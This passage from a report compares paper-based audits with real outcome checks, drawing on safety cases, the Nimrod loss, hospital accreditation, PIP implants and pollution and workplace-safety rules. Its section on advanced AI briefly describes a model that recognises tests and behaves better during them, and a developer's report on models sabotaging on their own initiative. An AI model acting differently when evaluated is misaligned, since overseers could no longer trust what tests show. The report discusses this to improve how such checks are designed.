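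In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* (2019), Waldman extended his argument to automated decisions, warning that companies could also turn procedural duties such as impact assessments into symbolic compliance. The EU's AI Act could allow this, because most providers will judge for themselves whether their accuracy is "appropriate". Suppose the supplier of the benefits software declares 80% accuracy because that is what its product achieves. Consultants put the figure into a template, and other suppliers copy it. A few years later, a regulator who has seen 80% in every file may assume it is the accepted standard, although nobody asked whether one wrong refusal in five was tolerable. This is a prediction, since the duties don't apply yet.

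Outside auditors might interrupt this process if their clients act on the findings. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) is the broadest study of the profession, drawing on a survey of 152 people involved in algorithm audits and interviews with ten leading figures. It recommended requiring both independent audits against clearly defined standards and disclosure of the main findings. Disclosure matters because a client who can keep a bad report private has less reason to fix the problem. But auditors' answers are weak evidence about what clients do, since an auditor may never see the system again after delivering the report. The auditors interviewed about New York's hiring law had trouble even getting the data they needed. To find out whether clients act on findings, someone would have to test the same system before the audit and again some months later.

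### When internal rules change conduct

A written rule can also be used against the organisation that wrote it. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company refused to promote a woman married to another employee and defended the refusal by citing its policy against employing relatives. The court examined the policy's wording and how the company had applied it, and she won. The company had often ignored the policy for men whose wives worked there, had not mentioned it to her until she filed her complaint, and could have promoted her without breaking it. If the company had not written the policy down, it could have described it however it liked.

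Records can have the same effect years later. The 2014 legal advice that cast doubt on income averaging did not stop Robodebt, but it stayed in the files and helped investigators establish what officials had known. If an agency has to write down how its software calculates monthly income, a future claimant's lawyer can compare that record with the regulation, even if nobody at the agency ever reads the record.

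These examples show that internal rules can help once an outsider examines them. Two studies of American factories look more generally at when an organisation keeps a promise to police itself. They concern a scheme in which the federal Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. A factory that signs up may check its equipment more carefully, or it may enjoy the regulator's goodwill and change nothing.

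Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed a sample of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

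The difference between watching a company and threatening it matters for audit design. Short and Toffel interpret it as a sign that a threat can undermine a company's own willingness to obey. A simpler possible explanation is that a company facing punishment by a regulator promises reform mainly to end the dispute, and has less reason to care about the promise once the dispute is over. Under either explanation, a deployer that adopts an ethics policy in the middle of a scandal deserves closer inspection than one that adopted the same policy earlier.

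The companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities which committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, but there was none for those with worse records. Facilities chose whether to make this commitment, so some of the improvement may have come from companies that were already becoming more careful.

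These results may be harder to reproduce for automated decisions. Environmental inspectors can visit a factory without waiting for a complaint, whereas New York's regulator relied mainly on complaints from applicants, who rarely knew how an employer had used its software. If internal rules work because regulators watch closely, an ethics office required by law is less likely to make a difference when the regulator has no practical way to inspect the software.

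Toffel and Short also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of facilities that had committed to police themselves. Again, the evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, but there was none for those with more troubled histories. Reducing scrutiny of facilities with clean records saves inspectors' time at little risk. A regulator of automated decisions could do the same only if it knew which deployers had been complying, and it can't know that about deployers it has never inspected.

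## Safety cases and the review of safety documents

A regulator that cannot practically inspect a system can ask the company behind it to explain in writing why the system is safe. This document, which engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) mentions international standards that recommend safety cases for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste.

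Unlike the records examined in a procedural-only audit, a safety case has to connect the evidence to a claim about the real world. The company chooses the argument, and the reviewer has to judge whether it is sound. A reviewer who only confirms that the document exists and has all its chapters is still doing a procedural check.

### A claim and a doubt that defeats it

Suppose the supplier of the benefits software writes a safety case for the claim that the software decides fewer than 1% of cases wrongly. The supplier argues that a decision can be wrong only if the income figure is wrong or the software misapplies the rule. The income figures come from the tax office, so the supplier treats them as reliable. To show that the software applies the rule correctly, the supplier cites a test in which it decided 300 old claims again and reached the same decisions as the agency's officials every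 time.

This is fairly good evidence, because software that got 1% of such claims wrong would have only a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if each of the 300 claimants earned a steady monthly wage, the software could pass any number of these tests by dividing yearly earnings by twelve. If one claimant in ten does seasonal work, and the software decides all of those claims wrongly, the true error rate is 10%. Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because if it is true, the evidence no longer supports the claim made about the software.

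A reviewer could find this defeater by reading, provided the document described the 300 claimants. She could also notice that a yearly total doesn't show which months someone worked. If the supplier wrote only that it had tested "representative" claims, she would have to see the claims themselves, and even that might not be enough. If the officials who decided the old claims had also divided by twelve, the software's results would match theirs for seasonal workers too, and only someone who recalculated the income from payslips would find the mistake.

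Some engineers try to sum up a safety case in one number, such as the probability that its claim is true. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of the proposed methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually present an example with a plausible answer, and seldom run an experiment or check the method against past projects. If engineers applied such a method to the supplier's 300 tests without questioning them, they would calculate high confidence in a false claim.

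### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, published in 2009. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained that leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees. The fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Fuel had leaked from Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s too, but nobody had taken the leaks as a warning.

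The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to its manufacturer, BAE Systems. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* adds that QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. According to Haddon-Cave, none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few knew the safety case existed.

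Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, which reproduces the review's summary, says that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was among these. The safety case also did not address the missing fire suppression.

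Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the ministry accepted all this with little review or challenge, and that neither it nor QinetiQ asked "intelligent questions". Haddon-Cave says that officials signed off the supposedly complete document during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Without a laboratory, anyone who counted the open hazards could have seen that the work was unfinished, and a mechanic could have pointed out the hot pipe. Nimrod is therefore better evidence of uncritical reviewing than of the limits of reviewing documents.

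Haddon-Cave concluded in his review that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Someone would still have had to act on the finding, for example by fitting fire suppression or grounding the fleet. He also thought that military safety cases had become dangerous because they lulled people into a false sense of security. That is harder to establish, because the Nimrod had flown with the same design flaw for decades, and the ministry might have kept flying it even if there had been no safety case.

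Many of the faults he found were common to other military safety cases. Consultants who had sometimes never seen the equipment wrote long documents, often to justify their invoices. In Stephenson's model of judicial review, a detailed record is a sign that the agency values its policy. But the customer for a safety case was paying for the detail, so a reader could infer very little from a document's length about how much thought had gone into it.

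Auditors did not correct this, since they tended to look at how a company had produced its safety case and not at what it contained. Haddon-Cave points out that a former railway inspector had already made the same complaint to an inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove, in London. The inspector said that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

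Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write them itself, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He asked for short, readable documents that gave most attention to the greatest dangers. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK MAA, the military aviation regulator set up after the review.

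### Whether arguing for safety biases the argument

The proposed name was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this the best-known objection to safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she notes that regulators differ greatly in how they decide whether a system is safe enough and what evidence they require. Her objection, which *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) restates, is that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. An engineer at the benefits agency who has to defend the software will test it on claims it can handle. If her job were to find a claimant the software treats wrongly, she might think of the fruit picker on the first day.

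The bias could also affect the reviewer. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list exchange between two engineers (Rae and Ladkin, 2014), Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's concern that a safety case draws the regulator into the company's way of thinking, when it should act as an adversary. Peter Ladkin asks in reply why the people who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. Those approvers also examine evidence selected by the manufacturer, although civil aviation does not generally rely on safety cases.

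Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, compares the two systems more directly. Its author knows companies that submit the same material about the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who use safety cases, and sees no systematic difference in how the assessors approach it. This is one experienced person's impression, and assessors under both systems could miss the same faults without anyone noticing.

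Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also defend safety cases but concede more. They reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies always write the safety case after the system is finished, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

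These positions are compatible if the bias affects every method that lets a company select its own evidence. Leveson's objection to safety cases in particular holds only if the bias is worse when the company has to write an argument. One could test this by planting known faults in a system and giving it to two groups of reviewers. One group would receive the company's safety argument, and the other would receive the same data with instructions to find ways the system could fail. If the second group found many more faults, regulators would have a good reason to change what they ask for.

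Some improvements to safety cases are worth making whatever the answer to this report's question. Haddon-Cave endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety-case specialists at the University of York, that whoever writes a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should state where work remains. Kelly also warned that a safety case needs someone other than its developer to challenge its assumptions, and that this person is often missing.

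### Checks that reassure without informing

A test can be as uninformative as a document. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people confidence "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The term applies only when someone carried out a specific activity, people intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and the organisation's beliefs stayed the same afterwards. This excludes a poster campaign, because nobody expects to learn anything from it, and a test that nobody carried out.

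Rae and Alexander looked for such activities in the official reports on four cases: battery failures on the Boeing 787, the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion and the deaths of four workers in an Australian home insulation programme. They listed every safety activity in the documents and excluded those with another explanation, such as a warning that people understood but did not act on.

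| Activity | What people concluded | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a nail through one cell of a Boeing 787 battery | A short circuit would not spread to other cells or start a fire | It spread in two aircraft in January 2013 |
| CT scans of every 787 battery | Fewer than 1% needed rejecting | The scanner settings were too coarse to show the defects |
| Calculation of the risk that foam would break off the shuttle's fuel tank | A 99% chance that none would come off the area in question | Investigators estimated a 10% chance of losing one piece of foam there |
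| A 472-page risk assessment of the control system for Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer | The preventer could be relied on | It failed because of a buckled pipe, which the assessment had not considered |

The CT scans of the batteries are the clearest example. A scanner that can't show a defect passes good and defective batteries alike, so inspectors learn nothing from a pass. Nobody falsified the scans, and the staff may have followed the inspection procedure perfectly.

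The safety assessment for the Boeing 787 put the chance that a battery cell would vent with smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of one such failure by then would have been about 1 in 190,000. Boeing reviewed its suppliers' analysis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's, but neither found the faulty assumption that fire would not spread. This weakens Ladkin's suggestion that civil aviation is free of the problem, but it doesn't show that confirmation bias was responsible, because Rae and Alexander classify these failures as simple errors of analysis.

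A reality check can also fail when it reveals a problem but people explain the result away. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to test the cement that sealed the well. The pressure rose again, and the crew should have concluded that the seal was leaking. Instead, they decided that surrounding fluid was squeezing the pipe, tried a different test on a smaller line and accepted that result. An outcome audit of the benefits agency could fail in the same way if the agency dismissed 20 wrong refusals as unusual cases.

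In the Australian case, paperwork may have left people knowing less than before. The government launched the insulation programme in February 2009. At a meeting that month, industry representatives warned of electrocution from foil insulation and reported deaths in New Zealand. Officials then held workshops, hired risk consultants and wrote a list of the programme's risks that left out training and workplace safety. Until October, auditors inspected fewer than 1% of installations and mostly checked documents for fraud. Four installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them electrocuted while using metal staples with foil.

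This case supports the claim that a procedural exercise can leave an organisation worse informed. But the officials might have set the warning aside even without writing a list of risks, since they had not asked for more information after the first meeting.

Rae and Alexander chose accidents in which investigators had already identified mistaken beliefs, and they accepted the official reports' causal claims. Their cases show how a check can reassure people without informing them, but not how often this happens, because a check that finds a defect in time, such as a CT scan, doesn't lead to an accident report.

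### What safety auditors miss and what they ask for

Safety auditors usually visit a workplace with a list of requirements, then tell managers what to correct. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, studied how these audits go wrong. They read 44 reports on major accidents and picked out statements about what an audit could have achieved but did not. For example, an investigator might write that a better audit could have identified a corroded valve. They sorted the statements into nine kinds of failure, in four groups:

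- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- They did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
- Organisations were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors concentrated on paperwork instead of operations or critical hazards, or praised an organisation while missing the threat.

Hutchinson and colleagues call the last of these "failing silently". It is the most relevant to automated decisions, because a company that passes an audit has no obvious reason to look again.

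The 2005 fire at Buncefield, a British fuel depot, was one of the accidents that made people question safety audits. Allford's *The process safety audit* reports that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, criticized auditors for checking that a safety system was in place but not whether staff used it or whether it worked.

Accident reports can't show whether audits usually help, because investigators write them only after something has gone wrong. They also know which hazard mattered, whereas the auditor had to choose among many. A more direct method is to look at what auditors ask organisations to fix. Hutchinson and his colleagues did this in *Audit masquerade*, a study he discussed on the safety research podcast The Safety of Work. They examined 327 corrective actions from audits and found only a weak connection with physical improvements in safety.

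Asked whether audits improve safety, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends." Corrective actions show where an audit directs effort. If auditors find that forklift drivers often pass close to pedestrians, they could tell the company to put up a barrier or revise its traffic plan. The barrier would separate people from forklifts, but the revised plan would do so only if someone changed the route. Still, a researcher who counts the revised plan as paperwork may be too harsh, because managers could use it to justify buying the barrier. To find out, researchers would have to return later and see what had changed on the site.

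An organisation may also have good reasons to want a document that does little for safety. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, note that some documents exist to let work go ahead, such as a safety plan that a contract requires before anyone can start. Writing such a plan is close to symbolic compliance, though the staff who write it may take it seriously. The paper is theoretical and does not count how many plans serve this purpose.

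The stronger claim is that writing such documents takes time away from making things safe. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. If this is right, documentation and accuracy compete for effort, as in the multitask model. The description fits what Haddon-Cave found, but it doesn't measure staff hours. A researcher could test the claim by recording how engineers' use of time changed when a company introduced safety cases, and whether they fixed more or fewer faults.

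### Safety arguments about advanced AI

Researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models, which can affect far more than one agency's decisions. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

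Each argument needs different evidence and has its own defeaters. A developer can argue that a model is unable to do something dangerous by reporting that it failed a set of difficult tasks. This evidence is weak if the testers did not try hard enough, because the model may succeed after better instructions or more training. To argue that the model is trustworthy, the developer can report how it behaved in tests. But a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could pass whether or not it is trustworthy. Those tests would be probatively blind in the same way as the CT scans.

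An outside reviewer's access determines what she can find. With only the published document, she can judge whether the conclusion follows from the stated evidence. If she also has the test records, she can check whether the developer summarised them fairly. To find out whether different tests would have given a different result, she needs to test the model herself or have the developer run tests she designs.

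Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried out a document of this kind in October 2025. Its pilot report on sabotage concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its models, acting on their own initiative, would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall assessment, but disputed parts of the reasoning and evidence. The ministry's reviewers did less than this for the Nimrod. To the extent that METR relied on Anthropic's tests, though, it assessed the argument without measuring the risk independently.

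Even with full access, such a reviewer would have no equivalent of the payslips that show whether the benefits agency decided a claim correctly. She can count how often a model fails a test, but she cannot measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be about a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, so a good record would barely distinguish that risk from a much smaller one. She therefore has to rely on the document's argument more than an auditor of housing claims does.

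## Hospitals, medical devices, pollution and workplace safety compared

Hospital deaths, workplace injuries and toxic chemical releases are common enough to count, unlike catastrophes caused by AI models. Inspectors and certifiers in these fields check procedures, and separate records show the results, so researchers can compare the two. The evidence concerns human work and machinery, not automated decisions, but it includes measured results, which the studies of New York's hiring audits lacked.

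### Two ways to inspect a hospital

A hospital must pass an inspection to receive payments from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The hospital can pay an approved private organisation to accredit it, as about three quarters of hospitals do, or have a state agency inspect it. The largest private accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the market. Accreditors' inspectors watch a broad range of hospital work, but they focus more on staffing, policies and procedures than on whether patients recover.

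*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014, for 15 medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and a separate patient survey. The figures below are adjusted for differences between the hospitals, and those for deaths and readmissions are also adjusted for how ill the patients were.

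| Result | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical patients who died within 30 days | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Surgical patients who died within 30 days | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Medical patients readmitted within 30 days | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Surgical patients readmitted within 30 days | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues made four main comparisons, so they divided the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by four. The difference in readmissions met this stricter threshold, but the difference in deaths among medical patients did not. They concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with mortality. That conclusion may be slightly too dismissive, because a difference of 0.4 percentage points is four deaths in every 1,000 medical patients, with a plausible range of one to eight.

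It is much less clear that accreditation caused the difference. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that the hospitals were too different in size to compare. The data partly support him. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those the Joint Commission accredited. Only four state-inspected hospitals had 400 beds or more, so any statistical adjustment for size relies heavily on assumptions.

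Lam and colleagues also had no uninspected hospitals for comparison. State agencies make unannounced visits every year, and the Joint Commission makes them every 18 to 36 months. One would therefore expect similar death rates whether both kinds of inspection prevented many deaths or neither prevented any.

The same limit applies to *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026), a newer comparison of two private accreditors. It covered 24 outcomes, including infections, complications and readmissions. The only significant difference was that fewer heart failure patients died in hospitals that the Joint Commission accredited. If the accreditors were equally good and the outcomes independent, there would still be a 71% chance of at least one significant difference among the 24.

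### What happens while the inspectors are there

Surprise visits allow a better comparison, because each hospital can serve as its own control. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission visited between 2008 and 2012. It compared Medicare patients admitted during a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. The timing of emergencies such as heart attacks doesn't depend on when inspectors visit, so the groups should have been about equally ill.

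Patients admitted during the visits were less likely to die within 30 days. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, mortality then returned to its earlier level. The inspectors' presence evidently improved care, perhaps by making staff more careful in following routines they already knew. But a hospital has inspectors in the building for very few weeks.

This benefit would probably carry over poorly to automated decisions, because the benefits agency's software divides by twelve whether or not an inspector is watching. But people who review automated decisions might behave differently during an inspection. For example, a doctor who normally signs a denial in 1.2 seconds might open the file.

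Overall, studies of accreditation look more favourable than Lam and colleagues' result. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five reported none, and no study found an overall negative effect. All the comparative studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered just two schemes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's.

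Several of those studies found lower mortality in hospitals that met most of the accreditor's standards than in hospitals that met fewer. This is evidence that a good inspection result is informative for patients or, in the notation used for the benefits agency's files, that *a* and *b* differ. It isn't evidence that inspection made any hospital better, since a well-run hospital may find it easier both to pass and to keep people alive. Another Danish study looked at improvement over time for patients with stroke, heart failure or ulcers, and found no larger gains with accreditation.

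*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* (2020), a South Korean study, compared the same hospitals before and after they gained accreditation in 2014. It found lower 30-day mortality among heart attack and stroke patients after accreditation. Hospitals that met the standards for patient care also had lower mortality than those that didn't. Treatment for both conditions may have improved everywhere over those years, so a comparison group would make the before-and-after result stronger.

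### Recommended treatments and deaths

An accreditor's checklist contains many items with no proven effect on patients. Process measures are narrower and record how often a hospital gave patients a recommended treatment, such as aspirin for a heart attack. Doctors often know from clinical trials how many lives the treatment saves, so checking steps should be more likely to work here than elsewhere.

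In *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006), Werner and Bradlow compared ten of Medicare's performance measures with deaths at 3,657 American hospitals in 2004. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of performance had a death rate 0.6 percentage points lower after 30 days, and 1.2 points lower after a year, than hospitals at the 25th percentile. The differences for heart failure and pneumonia were between 0.1 and 0.5 points, and some of those could have been due to chance. Even hospitals that did well on every heart attack measure had death rates only 0.8 to 1.8 points below those of hospitals that did badly on every one.

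The Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007) reports that a study by Ashish Jha and colleagues found that patients at high-scoring hospitals had 7 to 15% lower odds of dying from each of three conditions. If 10% of patients die at a low-scoring hospital, 8.6 to 9.4% would die at a high-scoring one. That difference of 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points is much like Werner and Bradlow's figures for heart attacks, though it seems larger when stated as odds.

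Even these small differences may not come from the treatments. Werner, Bradlow and Asch (2008) suggested that the measured treatment may save lives, or that hospitals that reliably give it may also be better at things nobody measures. They proposed separating the two explanations by comparing the difference between hospitals with the difference that clinical trials would predict.

Suppose trials show that a treatment saves two of every 100 patients who receive it. One hospital gives it to 95% of patients and another to 75%. The treatment should account for 0.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients at the first hospital. If the actual difference is 0.6, the remaining 0.2 must come from something else, such as better nursing. A regulator who made the second hospital give the treatment to 95% of patients could expect to prevent 0.4 deaths per 100 patients, not 0.6.

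If a step has no effect, such as a signature on a file, the whole difference would come from other causes. Requiring more signatures would then raise the score without preventing any deaths. This is the causal version of Goodhart's law. To rule it out, an auditor of automated decisions would need a separate test to estimate how many errors each required step prevents.

### Implants that passed their audits

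A medical device manufacturer in the European Union may need a certificate from a notified body, an outside certifier that the manufacturer appoints. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, to audit the quality system for its breast implants. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet the required standards.

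Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was not using an approved silicone, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). She also argued that unannounced visits and product tests could have exposed the fraud, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

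Some checks on paperwork, such as checks on invoices, are much more informative than others. Suppose a company sells 10,000 implants that hold 300 millilitres of silicone each, so it needs 3,000 litres. If its invoices show only 500 litres of the approved kind, the auditor knows that something is wrong without cutting open an implant. Invoices are also harder to falsify than a quality manual because the supplier has its own record of the sale.

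The Court of Justice held that the directive in force at the time gave a notified body no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. The body did have to take all the necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. But an auditor who sees neither the implants nor the invoices is unlikely to find such evidence, and may have to wait for surgeons or patients to report problems.

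The court left liability to national law and did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless. French and German courts had at first disagreed. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon found the firm liable to victims, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had ruled by then found it not liable.

Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* describes the uncertainty the judgment created about surprise visits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted later in 2017, made these visits part of routine supervision. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that an annex to the current rules provides for periodic on-site audits and device sampling.

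In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing these checks. The proposal would allow more remote audits, make regular audits less frequent and limit unannounced ones to cases with a specific cause, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Osborne Clarke notes complaints that some practices, such as reviewing a sample of technical documents every year, created work without obvious gains in safety. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, replied that the changes would put patients at greater risk, according to RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR/IVDR revision*. Both sides have money at stake, since manufacturers pay notified bodies for these audits.

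The two complaints concern different checks. Dropping the yearly document review could save a lot of work without making a fraud like PIP's much easier. Surprise visits are harder to replace, because an inspector who needs a cause before arriving unannounced is back in the position the Court of Justice described. It would help to know how many serious faults surprise visits have found that scheduled ones missed.

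PIP is a single case of fraud, so it can't show how often certified devices are unsafe. It is also an imperfect guide to honest mistakes. The supplier of the benefits software isn't hiding the division by twelve, and an unannounced inspector would see the same documents as one who made an appointment. Testing the product would catch both the fraud and the mistake. The EU's AI Act uses the same kind of conformity assessment, but most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess themselves, so no outside certifier will visit them.

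### Plants that had to plan

The best evidence in favour of procedural duties comes from pollution laws in 14 American states. In the 1990s, these states required plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk, but did not tell them what equipment to install or how far to cut their releases. This approach is called management-based regulation, and a critic could easily have predicted that it would produce only plans.

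Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested that prediction with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared changes at plants subject to these laws with changes at other plants. Total pounds released fell more at plants that had to plan. Those plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical.

Some of the plants in this study faced no such planning law, so the study can address a question that the hospital comparisons couldn't. The main doubt is whether the states that passed these laws differed from the others in other ways. Voters who want a planning law may also want stricter inspectors, and companies may respond to both.

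Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied a broader set of state pollution-prevention programmes. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that the programmes cut an average plant's yearly releases by 11 to 15%. These programmes offered technical advice, training, grants and awards, and some states charged filing fees or fined plants that failed to report. The estimate therefore doesn't isolate the effect of making a company write a plan, and some of the reduction may have come from free advice.

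Their separate results are more useful here. Plants responded to filing fees and reporting penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Technical advice reduced releases only of substances that no stricter rule already covered. Bui and Kapon also found that knowledge spread to plants in the same industry in other states. Studies that ignore this spread may underestimate a programme's benefit. If a programme cuts releases by 15% in its own state and by 5% elsewhere, a simple comparison between states would show an effect of only about 10%.

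A weakness of both studies is that they rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which plants report their own releases. An earlier version of Bui's work, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that fears a check may report honestly for the first time, so its figures rise while its pollution falls. If regulators can't check, the plant may instead report less while polluting more. In the Gujarat experiment, repeat measurements showed how far reported and actual pollution can differ.

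If the falls were real, one plausible reason planning worked is that a plant that traces where its chemicals go may discover it is throwing away material it paid for. In the two-effort model, *g* is negative because the review makes improvement easier, and *r* is positive because the plant saves money. A law could similarly make the benefits agency trace how its software turns tax records into monthly income, and an engineer might then notice the mistake. But correcting it would mean paying 200 more people, so the agency would have less reason than the plant to act on what it found.

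### Safer workplaces and safety certificates

OHSAS 18001, the basis for today's ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It required companies to have certain processes and procedures but set no maximum number of injuries. A company could hire an outside certifier to confirm that it met the standard.

Suppose certified workplaces have fewer injuries than others. Certification may have made them safer, or safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply for it. The invented figures below, in injuries per 100 workers a year, show how researchers try to separate the two effects.

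| Workplaces | Before certification | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Uncertified, but similar beforehand | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| All uncertified | 6.0 | 5.4 |

After certification, workplaces have 20% fewer injuries than similar workplaces without a certificate (3.6 compared with 4.5). This difference is the effect of certification, because the similar workplaces improved from 5.0 to 4.5 over the same period and the certified ones would probably have done so anyway. The gap between certified workplaces and uncertified workplaces in general is larger, at a third (3.6 compared with 5.4), because the certified ones were safer to begin with.

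Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures that employers had reported to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After matching them with similar uncertified workplaces and comparing the changes, the researchers estimated that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which workers had to change jobs or restrict their duties by 24%.

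This is a substantial effect for a procedural standard, particularly one whose certifiers are usually paid by the client. But matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. A new director who cares about safety might both apply for a certificate and replace dangerous machines, and the estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of the new machines. Certification could also change how companies record injuries. Better procedures might lead staff to report more minor injuries, which would hide part of the benefit, while a manager eager to protect the certificate might discourage reporting.

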